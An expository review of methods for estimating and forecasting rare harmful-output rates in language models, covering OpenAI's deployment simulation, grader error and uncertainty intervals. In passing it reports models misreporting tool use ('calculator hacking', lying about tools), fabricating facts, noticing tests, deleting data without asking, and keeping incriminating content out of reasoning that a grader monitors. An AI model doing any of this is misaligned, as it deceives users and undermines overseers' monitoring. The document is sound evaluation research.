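A harm rate for live traffic is an average over many prompts, and the rate for one prompt can poorly predict the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion to 150 per 100,000. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In 100 attempts per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewrites.

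If the developer drew prompts at random from traffic and had the variant answer them, harmful responses would be more common, but the prompts that lead to them would still be rare. Suppose all the harm in the running example comes from 1% of prompts, to which the real model responds harmfully 2% of the time. Even if the variant always responded harmfully to those prompts, 2,000 random prompts would yield only about 20 harmful responses. The standard error would be at least 4.4 per 100,000, compared with 0.9 in the first example. It would help to sample risky prompts more often and correct for this with a second weight.

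In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across prompts instead of between models. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing a particular behaviour and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts. If Q(n) is the value that only 1 in n prompts exceeds, they assume that −ln Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

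For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts the top 1% each have at least a 0.034% chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1.8% chance. Then −ln Q halves from 8 to 4 as prompts become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving with each tenfold step, it reaches 1 at the worst of 100,000 prompts, which should have a chance of around 37%. This forecast is for the most dangerous prompt, so it could be alarming even when the average harm rate is tiny.

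The main tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts.

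In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed sentence, whose probability Jones and colleagues could compute directly from the model, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller test, they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. They suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate each prompt's chance of harm, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a new style of attack could make the forecast far too low.

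### Searching for rare inputs

Some failures occur only on unusual inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem on language models with one, two and four layers. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would lead to a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

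The importance-sampling methods changed the inputs to favour the target token and reweighted the results. One method treated the input tokens independently, while the other changed them one at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that mattered together. The random walk did better on larger models. Both methods beat those that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and every method beat ordinary sampling.

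Importance sampling still has to find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random makes the probability of that code easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods based on activations, even though those did worse in their tests.

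Parulekar and Liu (2026) followed up on the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs using the known true rates, because their score is infinite for an estimate of zero. A developer wouldn't have those rates. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

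They also break a rare event into more common stages. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of five successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. They apply this to the model's activations, repeatedly keeping the cases closest to producing the target token and generating new ones nearby. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier activation method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The earlier method could do better when underestimates were penalised heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

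*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to longer text. It needs no unsafe variant because it samples from the original model and, during generation, shifts more of the sampling to partial responses that seem more likely to lead to the rare output. By contrast, steering requires access to the model's weights, and ALE requires the token probabilities of two versions of the model. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside researchers usually have it only for open ones.

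## Comparing predicted rates with rates seen after release

A new model has no traffic to sample before release, so a developer can only forecast its harm rate and check the forecast later. OpenAI has done this for several models in its GPT-5 series, using a method it calls deployment simulation, and has published both the forecasts and the outcomes. But the same automated grader labels the simulated and real replies, so the two rates can agree even if both are far from the rate human graders would find.

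### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader labels the replies, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader, with the same instructions, on replies that the new model wrote for real users. They also run an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.

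The conversations are real, so they contain few clues that the new model is being tested. When GPT-5.2 classified records of its own work, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

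The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 cover disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help on self-harm, and most of the other nine cover deception, such as lying about tools. The reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply. For the nine categories that don't cover disallowed content, it also read the reasoning trace, the text the tested model writes before it answers.

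### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
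|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
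| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate tripled.

The last column shows why the correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one release to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation across the 20 published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also nearly the same, at 1.47 and 1.53.

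The simulation did better at predicting large changes. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of them. It was more accurate for only three of the nine rates that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that their pipeline has a fixed bias, which matters most when rates change little.

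Comparing one simulation with another removes much of a fixed bias. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was far too low, but the simulation correctly predicted an increase. Across nine types of disallowed content and three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult real prompts.

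That comparison somewhat favours the simulation. Three of the six wrong predictions from the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model passed every test, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. For the 14 smaller changes, the prompts were right about nine and the simulation about eight. Nine of the 13 large changes also came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate for large changes but omits the weaker result in the comparison with the previous release's rates.

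### A preregistered test that changed along the way

Williams and colleagues publicly filed their forecasts and statistical tests for the GPT-5.4 study before seeing the results. They predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than both last release's rates and forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate.

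The team filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found a mistake in the code for the Challenging Prompts forecasts and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better. The table shows in how many categories the simulation did better at each stage, along with the p-value, which is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.

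| Forecasts | Against last release's rates | Against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each category's difference in score is equally likely to be positive or negative. Nine categories allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of signs. In the corrected analysis, 24 of these give the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

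The researchers say that this result should not be called confirmatory, although a p-value below 0.05 would normally count as a success. Preregistration limits false positives by preventing anyone from adjusting the analysis to suit the results, but here the inputs changed after the results were known. The corrections worked against the simulation, so there is no sign that the team was trying to produce a good result. Still, the only forecasts made before release passed neither test.

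The Challenging Prompts forecasts were also easy to beat. Each category's forecast came from a straight line fitted, on logarithmic scales, to the test results and real rates of only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the tests on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. That category and sexual content account for about three-quarters of the simulation's total advantage.

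The comparison with last release's rates also depends on a few common categories. The score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, and common behaviours have far higher counts than rare ones. Fabricated facts affected the average more than 700 times as much as self-harm did. The simulation scored much worse than last release's rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools, so the test provides little evidence about its accuracy for rare harms.

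### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / measured rate = (simulated rate, old conversations / simulated rate, new conversations) × (simulated rate, new conversations / measured rate).

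The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures how faithful the simulation is. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The second factor caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Chance can't explain the error on calculator hacking, because the forecast rate corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies and the real rate to about 70. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. They also think using only the most recent conversations would reduce the first factor.

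Tools are harder to simulate because their outputs depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an untested model could do real damage with access to live systems. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools' outputs. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to some services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them.

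### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

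Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with measured rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. They were much worse for six categories that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. WildChat contains little such work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real-world rate, even though the models that wrote the original replies predate the behaviour.

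Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning trace either. When the researchers hid the traces from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 for three models, a difference that could be due to chance. In the five-model version, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as certain. It roughly tripled, which makes sense because the final answer may show no sign that the model had doubts.

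### How rare a new kind of misbehaviour the audit can rule out

The third preregistered prediction was that the audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic would find no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a threshold of about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies. The audit found none. The threshold is based on the assumption that the audit will discover any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

If a behaviour has rate θ and the sample contains N replies, the expected number of cases is λ = Nθ. The actual number varies by chance, and for rare events the probability of seeing fewer than ten is very nearly

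e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!).

The researchers allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The expression falls to 0.5% when λ is 20, so a behaviour must appear 20 times on average for the developer to be nearly sure of seeing it at least ten times. With 700,000 replies, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. For a simulation of 200,000 replies before release, the same calculation gives 10 per 100,000.

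The threshold rises if the audit misses some cases. If the audit detects each case with probability r and must detect ten to report a new behaviour, the threshold is 2.86/r per 100,000. This is 5.7 per 100,000 if the audit detects half the cases and 29 if it detects a tenth.

A larger sample lowers that threshold, but it doesn't help if the audit can't detect a behaviour. For example, an automated auditor may classify a subtle form of flattery as politeness every time it occurs. If the auditor always misses one in five new behaviours, the chance of missing a given new behaviour is at least 20% at any sample size, so the promised 5% limit no longer holds.

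The only evidence that the audit misses so little is a retrospective run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before release. OpenAI reports that this was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied, so it was easy to find, and the researchers call the evidence limited. They could measure the audit's recall by planting ten examples of various untracked behaviours in a large sample and counting how many it reports. The audit also looks only for misaligned behaviour, so it could miss a new kind of disallowed content however often it occurred.

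### One grader for both the forecast and the outcome

Williams and colleagues define the reported rates as the outputs of a fixed grading procedure that "may be imperfect". Both factors in the error formula compare one set of automated labels with another, so neither includes the grader's own error. The formula omits a third factor, the measured rate divided by the rate that people would find, and its size can't be determined from how closely the forecast matches the outcome.

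Suppose a new model lowers the harm rate in the running example from 20 to 10 per 100,000, and the simulation reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. The example's grader flags 109 of every 100,000 replies both before and after release. The forecast is exactly right by OpenAI's measure, but the predicted and observed rates are both about 11 times the true rate.

False flags can also hide a bad simulation. If the simulated model produced only 2 harmful replies per 100,000 instead of 10, the grader would flag 102, and the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.07 when it is actually off by a factor of five. A grader that misses a certain kind of harm will miss it in both samples, which will also make the forecast look accurate.

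In the rarer categories, OpenAI's graders flag so few replies that they must wrongly flag a smaller share of replies than the example's grader does, although most of their flags could still be false. The agreement between predicted and observed rates supports the narrower claim that replaying old conversations can predict how often a fixed grader will flag replies after release. This can help detect changes between models, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both.

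The paper's only information on whether people have checked the graders is that OpenAI had validated them for earlier system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), with a citation to the GPT-5 card. The paper gives no sensitivity, specificity or rate of agreement with people for any of the 20 categories. Sheahan and Carroll call the production rates "ground truth", although the same kind of grader produced them.

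They did try a different grader in a separate test of 15 models from four companies. The original grader, a recent OpenAI model, checked the models' replies for any misaligned behaviour. They acknowledged that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3, an older OpenAI model, reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs of models. But two graders from one developer may make the same mistakes, and a ranking can stay the same even when every rate is far too high.

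People could partly check the forecast by grading every flag. The published rates imply about 2,200 flags across the 11 types of disallowed content in 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so this would take little more than the running example's budget. It would give the precision in each category and a confirmed minimum rate. Grading the flags in the simulated replies as well would show whether the forecast still holds once false flags are removed. Neither step would measure the harm that the automated grader missed.

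### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. It estimates, for example, that the grader would flag 8.6 of every 100,000 replies as harassment. It compares a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5, so that pipeline errors common to both largely cancel. Only two changes in disallowed content were statistically significant. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1 for each category and didn't correct for multiple tests, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

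The card discloses more about the graders' limitations than the paper does. It warns that the labels may lack precision, "especially for low prevalence behaviors", and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision than others. Fabricated facts had the highest measured rate of all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and affected the failed test against the last release's rates more than any other category did.

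The card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with real traffic, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Instead, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how faithful the simulation is, but not how well it predicts a model's behaviour before release.

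OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding work inside the company. On 54,218 tasks, the grader flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a drop of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so the simulation was less convincing than the one for ChatGPT. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness changed the drop only slightly.

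However, the grader judges these actions largely from the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from the grader missing more of these actions in Astra, and measuring Astra's real traffic with the same grader would not reveal this.

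## Reporting the uncertainty of a rare-harm rate

OpenAI reports its forecasts to the nearest 0.1 replies per 100,000, but readers also need to know how far off they might be. The usual formula for an uncertainty interval fails when human graders find few or no harmful responses. Even a sound interval accounts only for the errors the developer included.

### Intervals for zero and three harmful cases

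Suppose people grade n responses and find k harmful ones, an observed rate of p̂ = k/n. The normal interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

If k is zero, this interval has zero width, as the first section showed. The simple bootstrap, which resamples the observed grades, also gives a zero-width interval, because every resample contains only harmless grades.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by using the standard error at each possible true rate p instead of at p̂. It includes every p that differs from p̂ by at most 1.96 times the standard error at that p. When k is zero, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

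The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a sample contains k harmful cases, the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing k or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing k or more. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It adds half a harmful case and half a harmless one to the data and takes the middle 95% of the resulting beta distribution.

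The table gives 95% intervals per 100,000 for 2,000 uniform human grades. The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain the running example's true rate of 20.

| Method | No harmful responses | Three harmful responses | Coverage at a true rate of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −20 to 320 | 33% |
| Simple bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 350 | 33% |
| Wilson | 0 to 192 | 51 to 440 | 94% |
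| Jeffreys | 0 to 126 | 42 to 400 | 94% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 to 184 | 54 to 438 | 94% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 184 | 31 to 438 | 99% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared interval methods in simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary.

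The normal approximation works only if the sample contains enough harmful responses, and a sample of 2,000 from the running example contains too few, 0.4 on average. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of examples, but their simulated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so most of their samples contained plenty of both outcomes.

The extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval is justified for a safety claim because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, while the other methods reach 95% only on average over many rates. If the true rate were 130 per 100,000, graders would find no harmful responses in about 7% of samples of 2,000, and the Jeffreys upper limit for those samples, 126 per 100,000, would be below the true rate. Developers should also say whether a limit is one-sided. With no harmful responses in 2,000, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson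 upper limit is 184 per 100,000, while the one-sided limit, which the rule of three approximates, is 150.

Williams and colleagues smooth their rates with the Jeffreys prior, replacing k/n with (k + ½)/(n + 1), which keeps a forecast above zero. Without smoothing, they couldn't calculate the ratio between a forecast and an outcome when either count was zero, and a forecast of zero would get an infinitely bad score if even one case occurred. The added half case amounts to a trivial 0.25 per 100,000 in a simulation of 200,000 replies, but 25 per 100,000 in a sample of 2,000.

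The same paper's charts have error bars of one standard error, which should contain the true value only about 68% of the time even under ideal conditions. For extremist content, the smoothed GPT-5.4 forecast was 1.3 per 100,000. Two flagged replies in 200,000 would give about the same rate, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for two cases is 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. The rate measured after release was 4.6 per 100,000, above that interval. The interval accounts only for random variation in which replies entered the simulation, and the forecast had other errors.

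### Adding up the sources of error

Suppose the developer uses the earlier design, in which people grade all 1,180 flagged responses and confirm 180 as harmful. The developer divides 180 by a sensitivity of 0.90, measured on 100 outputs from attack tests, and estimates a rate of 20 harmful responses per 100,000. This time a second person rechecks the 180, which leaves 640 grades for randomly chosen unflagged responses. All 640 of these responses turn out to be harmless.

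If the estimate covers only that month's responses, the count of 180 has no sampling error, because people checked every flag. If it also covers the model's future traffic, the month is a sample, and a count of 180 independent events has a relative standard error of 1/√180, or 7.5%.

The events are not independent if a few users keep pressing for harmful replies. Suppose 100 users each received one harmful response and 20 users each received five, for a total of 200. The developer finds the variance of the total by adding up the squares of the users' counts, which gives 600 instead of the 200 expected if the events were independent. Tripling the variance raises the relative standard error from 7.5% to 12.9%.

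Survey statisticians call this factor of three the design effect. For groups of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of responses per group and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group. With 20 responses per user, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough to triple the variance. A uniform sample of 2,000 responses from the month hardly suffers from this problem, because it rarely includes two responses from the same user. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction to the standard error for clusters still gave poor coverage in small samples. It also gives zero when people find no harm. A Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage in their simulations.

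The measured sensitivity has a standard error of 0.03, or 3.3% of its value. This error is independent of the month's count, so the relative variances add:

√(0.129² + 0.033²) = 0.133.

Multiplying and dividing the estimate by e^(1.96 × 0.133), which is about 1.3, gives a 95% interval of 15 to 26 per 100,000. Without the allowance for clustering, the interval would be 17 to 23.

Language models and automated graders can give different answers when run again. In live traffic, the model writes each response once, so the month's count already reflects its randomness. The measured sensitivity also reflects the grader's randomness if the developer ran the grader once per output with the same settings. On a fixed set of prompts, however, variation between runs and variation between prompts are separate sources of error. For the capability tests in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI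 resampled the model's attempts at each problem. It warns that the resulting intervals leave out some of the variation between problems and can be too narrow when success rates are near 0% or 100%.

Second readings show how often readers disagree. If the second person agrees about 162 of the 180 responses that the first reader marked harmful, the confirmed rate is 18 per 100,000 by the first reader's judgement and 16 if both must agree. The developer should report both figures. Rechecking only the responses marked harmful misses harm that the first reader overlooked, so the second person should ideally also read some of those marked harmless.

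The largest uncertainty is whether the automated grader catches 90% of harm in ordinary traffic, as it did in the attack tests. The developer can't calculate a standard error for this, because the 100 known cases are not a random sample of harmful traffic. A sensitivity analysis instead shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions.

| Assumed sensitivity in traffic | Harmful responses missed | Harm rate per 100,000 | Chance that 640 unflagged grades find no harm |
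|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | 19 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 20 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 60 | 24 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 180 | 36 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 540 | 72 | 71% |
| 0.10 | 1,620 | 180 | 35% |

A developer who publishes the interval of 15 to 26 should publish the table beside it, because the 640 clean grades are compatible with every row.

### Intervals after shrinkage

The earlier example with 50 harm categories shows how intervals around shrunken estimates can cover the truth well on average but almost never in one category. The true and automated rates were 20 and 30 per 100,000 in 49 categories, and 100 and 10 in the blind one. A standard Bayesian interval around each shrunken estimate is

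estimate ± 1.96 × √(w × v),

where v is the variance of the human rate and w is the weight on it, which depends on the typical bias of the automated rates.

In the 49 ordinary categories, the interval extends 22 per 100,000 to either side of the estimate and contains the true rate 99% of the time. In the blind category, it extends 23 to either side of an estimate near 13, so its upper limit is about 36. The interval would reach the true rate of 100 only if people found more than 40 harmful responses in 2,000, and the expected number is two. Coverage in the blind category is therefore effectively zero, but average coverage over all 50 categories is 97%, above the 95% target.

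The interval is too narrow in the blind category because its width reflects the typical bias of about 10, while the bias in that category is 90. The average coverage would not reveal this. A developer can protect readers by printing the Clopper–Pearson interval from each category's human grades next to the shrunken one. For two harmful responses in 2,000, it runs from 12 to 361 per 100,000. This interval is very wide, but it includes the true rate and doesn't depend on the automated grader or the other categories.

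### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to decide whether the harm rate is below some limit, L. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this decision into a statistical test that uses an imperfect automated grader. The test assumes that the model is unsafe, with a harm rate of L or higher, and certifies the model only if the data make such a rate implausible.

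A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of

F_L = f + (s − f) × L,

where s is the grader's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, both estimated from a calibration set. The test certifies the model if the observed flagged share is below

F_L − 1.645 × √[ F_L(1 − F_L)/N + L² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ].

N is the number of automated grades, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless calibration outputs. The factor of 1.645 is meant to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model at 5%. Having few calibration labels usually lowers the threshold, which makes the test stricter.

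Feng and colleagues describe this as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem only bounds the chance of a false certification by 5% plus an error term that shrinks as 1/√N, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀. A random calibration sample of 2,000 from the running example usually contains no harmful outputs, so m₁ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may fail for rare events and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits as a remedy.

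The test also has little power in the running example. Suppose the limit is 150 per 100,000 and the calibration set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. If the grader wrongly flags one of the harmless outputs, the threshold is 70 per 100,000, and the model fails because its flagged share is 118 per 100,000. It passes only if there are no false flags, or three or more, which gives it a 45% chance overall. Human grades of 2,000 uniformly sampled outputs would certify the same limit if none were harmful, and the model has a 67% chance of producing such a sample. At a limit of 50 per 100,000, the model would pass the automated test about 1% of the time. Certifying that limit with human grades alone would take about 6,000 responses, none of them harmful.

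Feng and colleagues derive when the automated grader helps. With a large calibration set drawn at random from the traffic, their test is more powerful than human grades alone if

J² > [ L² × s(1 − s)/p + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ],

where J is Youden's J and p is the true harm rate. If p equals L, this is the same as Lee and colleagues' condition for when calibration beats direct counting. In the example with a limit of 150, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is about 10.

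The test can work well where failures are common. When Feng and colleagues tried it on toxic comments, hate speech and replies from Alpaca-7B, the false certification rate stayed near or below 5%. The test certified good models more often than human grades alone did when the automated grader was accurate, and PPI usually did better still. A version of the test given the grader's true error rates beat every practical method, which shows how much power the test loses by having to estimate them. In Feng and colleagues' main simulation, the limit on the failure rate was 25%, more than 1,000 times the harm rate in the running example.

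### What a test with no failures is worth

Certification usually relies on a clean result, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a result provides. The method compares two hypotheses, for example that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. The chance of n clean responses under the first, divided by the chance under the second, is

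[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n.

The further this ratio is below 1, the more a clean result favours the safer hypothesis. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

In the running example, 2,000 clean grades shift the odds between 20 and 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 by a factor of 1.2 toward the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds would still put a 45% chance on the higher rate. A tenfold shift would take about 23,000 clean grades, and even a model with the lower rate would produce a clean sample of that size only 10% of the time. If the alternative to 20 per 100,000 is a model that is never harmful, 2,000 clean grades still shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

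A single harmful response would be stronger evidence in the other direction, shifting the odds toward the higher rate by a factor of 1.6. If the higher rate is 1%, however, the 520 AdvBench prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so finding only one favours the lower rate.

Kaur bases the amount of evidence needed on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is safe start out even, the evidence must raise those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean responses at a rate of 1% but 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%. If at most 100,000 trials are possible, a clean result can't double the odds when the rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000.

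These limits apply to fixed prompts. An attacker who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has completed only one trial. If a skilled attacker would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attacker would also succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Developers therefore need to try the attack on a model known to be unsafe and, if possible, on one known to be safe.

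The formula also depends on the test prompts resembling real use. By two measures of textual similarity, Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to about 9,000 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. If a model produces no harmful outputs on a benchmark, that result limits how high its harm rate could plausibly be on similar prompts, but applying the limit to real traffic requires a further argument.

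### How developers report these rates

Published safety reports often omit the numbers needed for such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Anthropic's reports on Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4. Only one result in the nine included both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact denominator, and none of the documents reported the correlation between related outputs. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the most recent Anthropic document in it dates from May 2025.

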